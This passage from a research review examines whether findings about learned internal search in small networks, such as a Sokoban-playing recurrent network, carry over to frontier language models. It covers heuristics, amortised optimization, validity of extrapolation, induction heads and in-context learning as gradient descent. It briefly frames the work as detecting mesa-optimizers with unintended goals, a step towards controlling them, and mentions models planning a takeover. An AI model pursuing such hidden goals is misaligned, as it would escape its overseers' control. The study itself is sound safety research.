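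If universality holds for search, partial plans should grow, compete and get pruned wherever a frontier model plans. But universality concerns networks that face similar problems, as two Sokoban networks clearly do. The argument has to assume that proving a theorem or writing a program is similar enough to solving Sokoban, and this is its least secure step.

### Small networks as test beds

Toy networks could still be useful for testing research methods if frontier models turn out to work differently. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues, 2023) describes a maze project that uses small transformers similar to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The network receives a maze as a list of connected cells and has to write out the shortest path one cell at a time. Mazes and their solutions are well understood, so the researchers expected search to be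 easier to identify there than in a pretrained language model. Small networks also suited their limited computing budget. They planned to distinguish search from memorised patterns by testing the networks on larger mazes, mazes with loops and open fields.

tilmanr and colleagues expected that if they could demonstrate search and explain how it worked, the results would have implications for controlling more powerful language models. But they also thought it fairly plausible that their networks would learn no systematic search, and that internal search might be beyond small transformers of this type. Failing to find search in such a network would therefore be weak evidence about whether a much larger one searches.

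In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they want to be able to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. The Sokoban network has about a hundredth as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, which makes it practical to inspect every channel. *Pacing Outside the Box* presents the work as an early step towards detecting mesa-optimizers automatically and modifying their goals.

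The Sokoban research has already produced one useful lesson about methods. Taufeeque and colleagues could tell that the earlier probes were weak by comparing them with the path channels. Someone who trained a similar probe on a language model would usually have no such reference. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that their account comes from the network's weights and so should apply to any input, whereas the most extensive language-model explanations they discuss, those of Claude 3.5 Haiku, each apply only to a particular prompt.

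Sokoban provides only part of the ground truth, however. Researchers know which solutions to a level are correct, but they had to infer the network's algorithm using probes, interventions and weight inspection, the kinds of methods they want to test. A new method could agree with the current account and still miss part of the computation.

This argument supports a minimum standard for methods, but no conclusion about whether frontier models search. If a technique can't detect search in the Sokoban network, its failure to detect search in a frontier model is weak evidence that none is there. Success on the Sokoban network is less informative. Bush and colleagues' probes worked partly because the researchers could guess that the network would store a direction for each square, and nobody has an equally good guess about what a model would store while searching for a proof.

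Bloom expects the method for studying larger models to stay mostly the same, although those models will probably have more features and more complicated circuits, and researchers will know less about their training data. Even editing a feature may not carry over easily, since the features of a larger model may overlap or may not correspond to single directions in its activations. Bloom gives this as one reason to understand some simple models very well first.

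## The view that they do not

Starting with simple models makes sense only if some of the findings carry over to larger ones. In *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023) doubt that many will. They expect optimization inside large models to be far messier and more varied than in toy ones. They think studying how toy networks play chess to understand how future models might plan a takeover could be about as fruitful as studying how babies plan hand movements to understand how adults would plan a takeover. They wrote this before Taufeeque and colleagues reverse-engineered the Sokoban network.

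Sceptics might be making either of two claims, which need different support. The first is that language models don't search internally, at least within a forward pass. The second is that findings in toy networks are no evidence about language models either way. Someone could accept the second claim and still believe that language models search all the time. Small transformers have failed to learn search reliably as problems grow, and a sceptic might cite this in support of the first claim. But a sceptic who also holds the second claim can't consistently do so, because it rules out using toy findings as evidence.

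The sceptical case draws on four arguments. Few people hold all of them, and some of those who supply the premises are not sceptics.

### Researchers choose toy tasks that demand search

Researchers who want to study search pick tasks that are hard to do without it. NicholasKees and janus recommend training transformers on "searchy" data, such as mazes and chess games. They mean this as a research strategy, but sceptics can use the same reasoning to question whether the findings generalise. If a task is nearly impossible without search, a network that masters it will probably search, regardless of what training tends to produce on other tasks. Much of what a language model does, such as continuing a news article, doesn't obviously require search. The Sokoban result may therefore reflect the demands of Sokoban more than a general tendency of neural networks.

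Let G be the hypothesis that training favours search across a wide range of tasks, and N the hypothesis that it produces search only where the task forces it. If researchers find search (S) in a toy network, the odds change as follows:

P(G | S) / P(N | S) = [P(S | G) / P(S | N)] × [P(G) / P(N)]

As an invented example, suppose G and N start out equally likely, and a network trained on Sokoban learns to search with probability 0.95 under G and 0.90 under N. Finding search in that network raises the probability of G from 50% to only about 51%. For a task that simple heuristics handle almost as well as search does, the two probabilities might be 0.40 and 0.05, and finding search would raise the probability of G from 50% to about 89%.

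This argument partly supports the second claim only. It does not undermine the existence proof, because one example is enough to show that training can produce search, however researchers chose it. The most direct reply is that frontier models also face tasks that seem to require search, such as finding proofs and writing programs. Findings from Sokoban may be a better guide to how a model looks for a proof than to how it continues a news article.

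A network that learned to search even though its training data rarely rewarded searching would refute the argument. Researchers could test this by mixing puzzles into ordinary text in smaller and smaller proportions to see when networks stop learning to search. If networks still learned to search when puzzles were as rare as they typically are in real pretraining data, the choice of task would no longer explain the finding.

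### Many heuristics instead of search

Hobbhahn and Peigné expect a forward pass to work roughly like a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time to search through possible moves and relies on heuristics from years of play, many of which came from slower, explicit analysis. The move approximates the result of a search, but no search takes place in that second. They expect a forward pass to use a similar "complicated stack of heuristics" that borrows pieces from different optimization procedures.

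Their main reason is architectural. A clean search procedure repeats the same simple step many times, and they think building one into an ordinary transformer would waste its weights. They add that they would need to rethink this if networks became more recurrent. The Sokoban network is recurrent, so its search doesn't contradict their argument. Astra is reportedly recurrent too, so their argument may not cover it.

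Their statement of this view includes predictions, unlike many others. They expect that a general-purpose model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, doesn't call an internal optimizer when it plays chess. They also expect it to use different circuits for chess and Go, even though the same search algorithm could in theory play both.

*Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is* defends a stronger version, on the grounds that stating a strong claim is useful even if it might be false. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function that the network learned from its data, such as a lookup or arithmetic. In its account, each layer contains several heuristics, and later layers use the outputs of earlier ones. The post acknowledges as a serious weakness that almost any computation is a bag of heuristics if the bag is large enough, which makes some versions of the hypothesis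 unfalsifiable.

The kernels in the Sokoban network follow simple local rules, such as copying a path's activation to the next square or weakening a path that meets a wall. Each rule could be called a heuristic, but together they build routes and choose between them. A sceptic who claims that a model uses heuristics rather than search therefore also needs to explain how the heuristics combine.

The same difficulty arises in the post's comments, which discuss an experiment with shift ciphers, where every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was unusually good at shifts of 13, by far the most common kind, which suggests specialised heuristics. It also did better on small shifts than on large ones, as it would if it worked through the alphabet step by step. One reader took this as evidence of real algorithmic reasoning, at least when the model writes out its steps.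 The post's author replied that the model might have a heuristic for moving a letter one place and be able to chain it only a limited number of times, which would explain the result equally well.

The heuristics view also came up in an online exchange about sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking activations down into features. One participant argued that a network has too few weights to store a separate algorithm for each of a million narrow tasks, so it has to reuse more general ones, and probably does so more as it becomes more capable. Another replied that this was far from obvious, and that frontier models could very plausibly owe their abilities to a huge number of crude heuristics. That would fit findings that sudden shifts to a general solution during training are much rarer in language models than in toy ones. The second participant acknowledged that the frontier models of the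 time might have important limitations, and that neither side could prove its case. The need to reuse algorithms is probably the best argument against the heuristics view.

*Against LLM Reductionism* offers some support for that argument, pointing to small transformers that learned fully general algorithms for modular and binary addition. These examples show that transformers can learn more than shallow patterns, but they don't show that language models plan, because the networks are toys and addition doesn't require search.

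### Direct and amortised optimization

Beren Millidge's distinction between direct and amortised optimization puts the heuristics argument in a more general form. A direct optimizer works out the best response afresh in each situation, like a chess program that examines a tree of possible moves. If U(x, a) is the value of taking action a in situation x, it computes:

a*(x) = argmax over a of U(x, a)

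where argmax picks out the action with the highest value. An amortised optimizer does its work in advance. Training starts from a set D of situations paired with good actions, and looks for weights φ that make a function f give similar answers:

φ* = argmin over φ of the average of L(a, f(x; φ)) for all pairs (x, a) in D

Here L measures how far the function's answer is from the good one, and argmin gives the weights with the smallest average error. To answer a new question, the network only has to compute f(x; φ*).

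"Amortised" means that the computation used in training is spread over many uses. Suppose a direct optimizer uses 500 units of computation on each answer, while an amortised one uses a million units in training and then one unit per answer. After about 2,000 answers, the amortised optimizer has used less computation in total. Frontier models produce far more answers than that, so there is a strong economic reason to do as much of the computation as possible during training.

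A direct optimizer can play chess given only the rules and enough computation, whereas an amortised one needs a very large number of games, and its play in unfamiliar positions depends on how well it generalizes from them. If language models are almost purely amortised, their planning should get worse as problems differ more from the training data, and they should gain little from extra computation within a forward pass.

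Few systems are purely direct or purely amortised optimisers. Beren Millidge's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" treats the two as ends of a spectrum. Go programs such as AlphaGo use learned guesses to decide which moves to search. Even if a model compares ten plans internally, most of its success may come from the heuristics that generated them.

An amortised training method can also produce a network that does some direct optimization. A commenter on the summary notes that a direct optimizer sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer. Reinforcement learning gave the Sokoban network a fixed function from boards and memories to moves, which is amortised optimization, but that function includes building and comparing routes for the current level. Millidge allows for this, but expects powerful internal optimizers to be difficult to implement in a transformer because its forward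 pass has a fixed length. The distinction between amortised and direct optimization therefore clarifies the sceptics' claim about language models, but doesn't show that it is right.

To refute the claim, researchers would need to find several candidate plans in a pretrained model's activations during a single forward pass, along with some evaluation of each, and show that changing the evaluation changes the choice. Researchers have decoded plans from language models, but that is not enough, because an amortised function can produce a plan without comparing it with alternatives. Finding that a model used the same circuit to look ahead in both chess and Go would count especially against Hobbhahn and Peigné's view.

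One reader of their post mostly agreed but still expected large models to contain general problem-solving circuits that many parts of the network use, even if those circuits look nothing like a textbook search algorithm. The reader also accepted that insights from toy models won't transfer directly, but recommended starting with these models because nobody yet knows how to study planning in anything more complicated.

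### Written reasoning in place of internal search

Unlike the Sokoban network, a language model with a chain of thought can search in its written text. Training strengthens whatever already earns reward, so once a model backtracks competently in writing, it may gain little from learning to backtrack in its activations.

Part of this argument comes from Hobbhahn and Peigné, who think transformers very likely can't internally run searches of variable length, such as tree search. In their ranking of how dangerous a system's planning could become, they put a language model that plans on a scratchpad or in other external memory above one that only reasons step by step in its context.

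The argument applies mainly to training that rewards written reasoning, which comes after pretraining. During pretraining, a model must predict each token of existing text without writing notes first. People who write proofs usually know from the first line where the proof is going, so a model that can work out the likely ending will predict the beginning better. Pretraining could therefore favour some internal foresight before the model learns to use a chain of thought, and later training might build on it.

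Text also carries little information per token. In the discussion of *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, one participant estimates that each token can add about 10 bits of optimization, enough to pick one option out of roughly 1,000. Many tokens may add up to a lot, though the participant isn't sure that the bits simply add. To compare many half-finished plans in text, a model would have to write each one out, whereas its activations could hold several at once. The model still has to select which lemma to write next. It may do this by heuristics or by a short internal search, and the text alone doesn't show which.

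Researchers could test the argument by giving a model unfamiliar planning problems and preventing it from writing before it answers. If it still solved nearly as many as it does with writing, and disrupting candidate plans in its activations made it fail, then written reasoning would not have replaced internal search. A large drop in performance would fit the argument, but it would also occur if the model normally combined short internal searches with longer written ones.

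If the argument is right, it supports the first claim only for a single forward pass. The model could still use the text it writes to search for ways to reach a goal that nobody intended. Researchers should then look for search in that text, rather than in the activations that probes designed for Sokoban measure.

### Components with several jobs

Chris Olah, lead author of *Zoom In*, described an early attempt at Anthropic to find out how language models do arithmetic. Looking only at arithmetic expressions, Olah quickly found interesting patterns and began to build an explanation. The explanation failed on the full range of training data, because every component that seemed to have a role in arithmetic also did other things, and often did mainly those.

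Olah blames superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping combinations. Many circuits then share the same components. Most of these circuits are inactive on narrow data, so the one still active looks cleaner than it is. Olah's investigation was casual, and Olah still suspects that the arithmetic has a good explanation, but one that researchers can't find until they deal with superposition.

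The Sokoban network faces only one task, so its path channels can specialise in storing routes. A language model that plans a proof in one conversation and a holiday in another may have no such channels, and the components it uses for planning may mostly do other things. A similar worry applies to narrow experiments on language models. In the comments on *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses a well-known study of how a small language model works out which of two people receives something. After skimming at least 10,000 passages of web text, the researcher thought the study's exact task was far from central to what the model normally does.

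This argument is about how a mechanism is arranged, so it gives no reason to think that language models don't search. A search could run across shared components and be harder to find. Sharing may also be less of a problem for important functions. Olah thinks that a network with enough capacity will give sufficiently important features their own components. His example is induction heads, which are mostly specialised attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. If foresight is as important in a language model as copying is, it might also get its own components.

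Olah does not conclude that toy models are useless, and might prefer training one on a narrow task to studying a real language model on the same task. An explanation of the toy model is more likely to be true of the network under study, and its limits are easier to see, although it is unclear how closely the toy model's circuits resemble those of a larger model. To test the resemblance for search, researchers could use mazes to locate a planning mechanism in a language model, then record what the same components do across the model's ordinary training data. The argument would fail if those components were active mainly where the text requires planning, and if disabling them impaired planning in proofs and programs as well as in mazes.

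## The view that each kind of conclusion must be judged separately

A third view is that each conclusion from the toy networks must be judged separately, whereas the two views so far mostly treat the findings as a whole. One conclusion about the Sokoban network might apply to a frontier model even if another from the same experiments does not. Judging a conclusion means working out what would have to be true of the larger model for it to hold there.

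*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) provides the tools for judging each kind of conclusion separately. Foundation models, which include frontier language models, are large models trained on broad data. Training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, so researchers can rarely train several versions to test the effect of a change. Instead, they experiment on something cheaper, which requires assumptions they often leave unstated.

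### Recipes and treatment effects

A training recipe, written ψ, is everything developers control when they train a model, including the architecture, the data and the random seeds. A treatment, a, is a change to the recipe, such as adding mathematical text. An outcome, y, is any property of the trained model that researchers care about. König and colleagues define the treatment effect as:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

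Here y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) is the outcome without it, and E is the average over uncontrolled random variation. The ψ matters because the same change can have different effects under different recipes.

An experiment on a toy recipe ψ′ has external validity for a target recipe ψ if the effect is the same under both:

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′)

Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers test whether adding recurrence makes a trained network more likely to compare several plans internally. Under a puzzle training recipe, recurrence raises the share of training runs that produce such a network from 20% to 80%, an effect of 60 percentage points. Under a language-model recipe, it raises the share from 70% to 75%, an effect of 5 points. The two effects differ by 55 points, so the conclusion about recurrence doesn't carry over, even though most networks with recurrence search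 internally in both settings.

Exact equality is a demanding standard, and for many purposes knowing that the effect has the same direction would be enough. König and colleagues also allow for effects that change predictably with size. For example, the best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, usually falls as models grow.

### Why small models can't settle the matter

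According to König and colleagues, experiments on small models can't show by themselves whether their results extrapolate. Testing that requires further experiments at a larger scale. A trend across ten small models might continue or change at larger sizes, and the ten results are consistent with either.

Extrapolation sometimes works very well. König and colleagues cite developers at DeepSeek, who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. But such successes mostly concern how well a model predicts text, which improves smoothly with size, and extrapolation is less reliable when the recipe changes in other ways. DeepSeek's small models were also scaled-down versions of the large one, whereas the Sokoban network differs from Astra in more than size, so applying conclusions about it to Astra requires a larger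 extrapolation.

A modest change in training settings can reverse a result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The original version gave better results at one learning rate, but the stricter version gave better results at a slightly higher one. The researchers then ranked 23 datasets using the small model and compared the ranking with that of a carefully tuned billion-parameter model. The rankings disagreed badly when the small model used a standard learning rate, but their correlation exceeded 0.95 when it used a much smaller one. The small model could therefore be a good guide, but Wang and colleagues needed the larger models to confirm it.

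If researchers skipped the experiments and instead compared published models to find what the ones that search have in common, they could mistake an effect of data for an effect of architecture, or the reverse. Newer models tend to differ from older ones in both at the same time.

Studying the toy may seem pointless if the target has to be studied anyway, a problem the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott explains Steel's solution with research on aflatoxins, poisons that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Researchers couldn't ethically give aflatoxins to people to see which animal was the better guide, so they compared how each species processes the poison. The first stage was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified it very effectively, while rats and humans did not. This showed that the rat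 was the better model, without researchers having to trace the whole process in humans.

Something similar might work for search. Researchers could check only the stages where a language model is most likely to differ from the Sokoban network, without a complete account of how the model plans. For example, they could test whether it holds two candidate plans at once and whether weakening one strengthens the other. Outsiders could do this with open models, though not with Astra.

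### Abilities that appear only above some size

An ability is emergent if small models lack it and it appears once size or training computation passes some threshold. König and colleagues point out that, by definition, nobody can study such an ability in models below the threshold.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, provide an example from the Qwen-3 family of open language models. They gave each model sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", the model has to anticipate the noun "accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", the more common article. Those with 4 and 8 billion did better, and the one with 14 billion chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it. Someone who tested only the two smallest models would have found no sign of this ability in their answers.

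Some apparent thresholds come from the way researchers score the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Schaeffer and colleagues' objection that all-or-nothing scores can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. If a model gets each step of a ten-step plan right independently with probability p, it gets the whole plan right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and 98%, a researcher who scores individual steps sees steady progress, but one who scores whole plans sees the success rate go from 3% to 11%, 35% and 82%.

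*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) holds that scoring explains many reported jumps but that others reflect real transitions. Researchers do not yet know whether they can forecast a threshold from small models and their internal variables. The Qwen results are somewhat encouraging. Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned noun inside the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, and amplifying these features fivefold greatly improved the models' choices where "an" was correct. The ability was therefore partly visible inside models that often failed the task. In the smallest models, however, such features were rarely active, so looking inside them would have given little warning.

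There is no single size at which planning begins. The Sokoban network has less than 1/400 as many parameters as the smallest Qwen model, yet it plans much further ahead than one noun. Any threshold depends on the training recipe and the task. Greater size might also make some search unnecessary, if a large model can immediately produce good answers that a smaller model has to search for.

### Four kinds of conclusion about search

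Applied to learned search, König and colleagues' framework suggests separating four conclusions: that training can produce search, that the network uses a certain algorithm, that certain training conditions favour search, and that a certain method detects it. König and colleagues don't discuss learned search or sort conclusions by kind themselves. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, provides a precedent for such sorting. It treats external validity separately for claims about observed patterns, trained models and learning algorithms.

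The Sokoban network is enough to show **that search can be learned**, whether or not the finding transfers to other networks. To conclude that a frontier recipe can also produce search, we need reason to think that the architecture can carry out the computation and that training rewards it. Finding planning under more recipes makes the result less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one network. Bush and colleagues, for instance, also found evidence of planning in versions of the DRC that run their layers only once per move. But all these networks are small and play grid games, and the claim that a particular frontier model searches needs evidence from that model.

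**Which algorithm the network uses.** The account of routes that grow from boxes and targets and get pruned at walls is much more specific. For it to apply to a language model, the model would have to build partial plans from both ends and abandon those that meet an obstacle. Planning backward requires a known end point, which a model has when it is asked to prove a theorem but usually lacks when it is asked for a short story, so the algorithm might transfer to only some of a model's tasks. The answer also depends on what counts as the same algorithm. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes of correspondence for judging this.

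The evidence has to match the claim as well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal claims to diagnose mismatches between evidence and claim. For example, decoding a plan from a language model wouldn't show that the model prunes plans as the Sokoban network does. To show that, researchers would have to intervene on the pruning and change the plan in the predicted way.

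**Which training conditions favour search.** The treatment-effect formula applies most directly to this kind of conclusion. Taufeeque and colleagues compared the DRC with a smaller version, which has one layer that runs once per move, and with a network that has no recurrence. Their main findings held in the smaller DRC. For the non-recurrent network, they report only a plan that causally affects its moves. One might conclude that recurrence favours plans that keep improving with time. This transfers only if adding recurrence to a language model would have a similar effect, and it might not, because a language model can already extend its computation by writing.

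Even within Sokoban, whether longer training makes the network rely more on thinking time depends on which levels the researchers use. As training continued, the benefit of waiting before the first move grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, probably because the network had learned to solve more of the medium levels without waiting. Bush and colleagues list the roles of architecture and environment among the questions for future work. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) investigates where planning information sits in language models during a forward pass and whether it moves. The results suggest that this depends on the model's scale and architecture, and doesn't follow simply from strong representations of the plan.

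Substitutes for pretraining also pose what König and colleagues call a threat to construct validity, because the experiment may measure the effect of a different treatment. Many privacy researchers fine-tune a finished model on private data because they can't repeat its pretraining. This overestimates how much the model would leak if it had seen the data in pretraining, since fine-tuning often repeats the same data, while a model typically sees each document once in pretraining and soon forgets the early ones. Similarly, fine-tuning a language model on Sokoban until it plans would show what Sokoban adds to a finished model, not whether pretraining on text produces search.

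Some conclusions are about which methods detect search. A method that works on the Sokoban network, such as linear probing, would also have to give the right answer in language models, both when they search and when they don't. Checking this requires language models for which the answer is already known. A bridging experiment, on a system between toy and frontier, might provide them. The general procedure of probing is more likely to transfer than the Sokoban probes, which are specific to the squares of a board.

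False positives are a particular risk. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning. *searching for searching for search*, a forum post mostly written in 2022, is more pessimistic and suggests that looking for search raises such serious conceptual problems that it may not be worth doing. The later work on path channels answers this objection well for the Sokoban network, but less well for language models.

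These four conclusions partly depend on one another. To measure how recurrence affects search in a language model, researchers need a way to detect search there. If their method misses it, every change to the recipe will seem to have no effect. A method that looks for competing routes also assumes something about the algorithm. Detection therefore has to come early, even though it is one of the harder things to transfer.

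### What the three views predict

The view that each conclusion must be judged separately makes testable predictions, despite the obvious complaint that "it depends" fits any result. It predicts that the same change will often have different effects under different training recipes, and that some conclusions from a toy network will transfer while others from the same network will not. The view would lose much of its appeal if effects measured in toy networks kept reappearing at similar strength in language models, or if they never did.

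The table compares the three views on five points. Nobody has committed to every prediction in a column, and several are inferences from the arguments.

| | The findings carry over | They do not | Each conclusion separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and size | Varied problems that need foresight produce search, and larger networks search further | Networks search only where the task forces them to; extra size mostly adds heuristics | The effects of data and size vary with the recipe, and some appear only above a threshold |
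| Architecture | Ordinary transformers also learn to build and compare plans, and loops let them search for longer | Transformers of fixed depth rely on heuristics; search like the Sokoban network's needs recurrence | Search may appear in both, but with different algorithms; looped models are the closer match to Sokoban |
| Objective | Reward and next-token prediction both favour internal search where foresight helps | Predicting tokens mostly produces fast, stored responses, since it doesn't require search | Changing only the objective changes how often search appears, by an amount Sokoban can't reveal |
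| Plans inside language models | Models hold several candidate plans, and changing how they evaluate these changes the choice | Researchers can decode plans, but these are short and models don't compare them with alternatives | Some models plan on some tasks; evidence of a plan often comes without evidence of the Sokoban algorithm |
| Outcome reinforcement | It strengthens search within the forward pass, as it did in Sokoban | It mainly improves written reasoning and the use of existing abilities | The effect depends on what pretraining provided and whether the model can write before answering |

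## How earlier findings from small models fared in large ones

Earlier attempts to extend findings from small models to large ones give a rough idea of what tends to carry over. Several of these findings concern in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt without any change to its weights.

### Induction heads

Each attention layer in a transformer has several attention heads that work in parallel. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a text and the model now reads "Ada" again, an induction head finds what followed the first "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each token, which token came before it. A standard transformer therefore needs at least two layers to form induction heads.

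Researchers at Anthropic worked out the induction-head mechanism in two-layer models with attention steps but no feed-forward steps. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then studied 34 transformers, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much the loss, a measure of next-token prediction error, fell between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than one layer, this drop grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed over the same period.

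One-layer models showed neither change. When the researchers altered the attention step so that a single layer could form induction heads, the jump appeared there too. Removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small models, and almost eliminated it in those without feed-forward steps. The researchers had no such test for their largest models. They argued that a shared mechanism was the simplest explanation, since the measurements looked alike at every size, but they advised caution about extrapolating this far.

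In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters to compare induction heads with function vector heads, whose activations encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Each prompt contained ten examples of a task, followed by a new case to answer.

In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm to accuracy as removing random heads, as long as the strongest function vector heads were kept. Without that exception, removing induction heads seemed to hurt accuracy, but some induction heads also act as function vector heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the strongest induction heads still did a lot of harm. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

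Olsson and colleagues had asked why, if the mechanism changed with model size, none of their measurements showed it. This is probably because their score doesn't track accuracy on tasks like these. In most of the larger models, removing induction heads still affected that score more than removing function vector heads did.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen induction heads by training models of up to a billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with short random sequences that each appeared twice in a row. The induction heads became more active, but the models didn't consistently get better at learning from examples. On simple tasks such as capitalising a word, the largest model did best when it had trained on ordinary text alone.

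The prediction that large models contain induction heads therefore held up, but the claim that these heads drive most in-context learning did much less well. Something similar could happen with search. Researchers might find competing plans in a language model and then discover that it chooses well without them.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

The next case is closer to learned search because it concerns a supposed mesa-optimizer, the one that Taufeeque and colleagues set aside as not agentic. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) argued that a transformer can learn to do something equivalent inside a forward pass, using the examples in its prompt as training data.

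In their main experiments, each prompt contained ten inputs xᵢ with outputs yᵢ, all produced by the same random linear function, and the network had to predict the output for a new input x. Suppose a simple model predicts Wx. With N examples and a learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes W by:

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

If W starts at zero, the prediction after this step is:

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

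The gradient step adds up the example outputs, giving more weight to examples whose inputs resemble the new one. Attention also computes a sum weighted by similarity, so a simplified version called linear attention can reproduce the gradient step exactly.

In an invented example, the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and η = 0.2. One step gives a prediction of 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. A second step raises it to 4.5, closer to the correct answer of 6.

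von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single layer of linear attention on such problems to see whether it would find this solution by itself. Its predictions almost perfectly matched one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched their construction. They called the trained networks mesa-optimizers and suggested that in-context learning in language models arises through similar mechanisms. They also expected their findings to explain only a limited part of the process.

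Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that this conflated the claim that a transformer can carry out gradient descent after training on regression problems with the claim that ordinary pretraining on text makes it do so. They tested the second claim on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by giving it up to eight examples in the prompt and comparing its answers with those of a copy fine-tuned on the same examples.

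The model and gradient descent favoured different tokens. Reordering the prompt changed the model's answers, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. Variants of gradient descent that are sensitive to order were still less sensitive than the model.

Shen and colleagues also make a weaker argument, based on how many weights are zero. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the entries in certain weight matrices would be zero in a model like LLaMA, which is far from true of the real model. But von Oswald and colleagues point out that only certain products of the matrices need to match, so a model with far fewer zeros could do the same computation. Shen and colleagues also couldn't test every part of the network that might hold a small internal model. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

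Dai and colleagues claimed to find the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent in ordinary pretrained models, by showing that examples in the prompt and fine-tuning change a model's activations in similar ways. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on a 1.3-billion-parameter model and added untrained networks, which can't learn in context, as a control. The untrained networks scored at least as well overall as the trained model on one of the two similarity measures.

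Deutch and colleagues also noticed that ordinary gradient descent uses information from later layers to update earlier ones, which a forward pass can't do. A version without this feature fitted better, raising the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 on one measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the other. These scores are still low, since 1 would mean that both methods pushed the activations in the same direction. This work doesn't refute von Oswald and colleagues, because it concerns fine-tuning of the whole model, whereas the toy result concerns a small model represented inside the network.

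A later result seems to revive the claim but doesn't settle it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that adding context to a transformer block has exactly the same effect as leaving the context out and changing one of its weight matrices. If a is the output of the attention step without the context, a′ the output with it, and W the first weight matrix of the feed-forward step, the change is:

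ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying W + ΔW by a gives Wa′, which is what the block would compute with the context. The network never calculates ΔW, and the equation holds even for untrained weights, so it isn't evidence that training produced an optimizer. Dherin and colleagues also note that any sequence of weight changes can be rewritten as gradient descent on some objective. They ran their experiments on linear functions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory and tests it on a five-layer regression transformer, but leaves language models to future work.

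The result has held up in its original toy setting, but nobody in this exchange has shown that it describes a pretrained language model. The control that Deutch and colleagues used would also be useful in research on search. If a measure of planning gives an untrained network the same score as a trained one, it isn't measuring anything the model learned.

### Sudden changes during training

Small networks sometimes memorise their training examples and then, much later, suddenly learn to solve new ones. Researchers call this grokking, and the best-known examples are small transformers that learn modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Grokking typically takes many passes over a small dataset. A language model usually sees each document only once in pretraining, so it has less opportunity to memorise everything first. We might therefore expect grokking to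 be rarer in large runs, and one participant in the exchange about sparse autoencoders said it was.

Induction heads formed abruptly at every model size Olsson and colleagues studied, provided the model had more than one layer. In large models, this happened within the first 1–2% of training. The timing is less precise for those models because the researchers had only about 15 checkpoints per run.

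Function vector heads, which matter more than induction heads for learning from examples, develop later and more slowly. Yin and Steinhardt followed both kinds through the training of seven Pythia models, whose developers released copies saved throughout training. Induction heads, the simpler mechanism, emerged suddenly around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end. Many of them had started out as induction heads, while none changed in the other direction. If search developed this gradually in a large model, researchers who looked for a sudden jump in its abilities would miss it.

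### Previous-token heads in the Pythia models

To say that a mechanism carries over, one has to say what would make it the same mechanism. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, gives the example of a researcher who finds two heads in layer 4 of a small model that link adjectives to their nouns. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect heads with the same numbers to do this job in another model. Trott's five axes are ways in which two mechanisms could still correspond:

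- Functional: they do the same job.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
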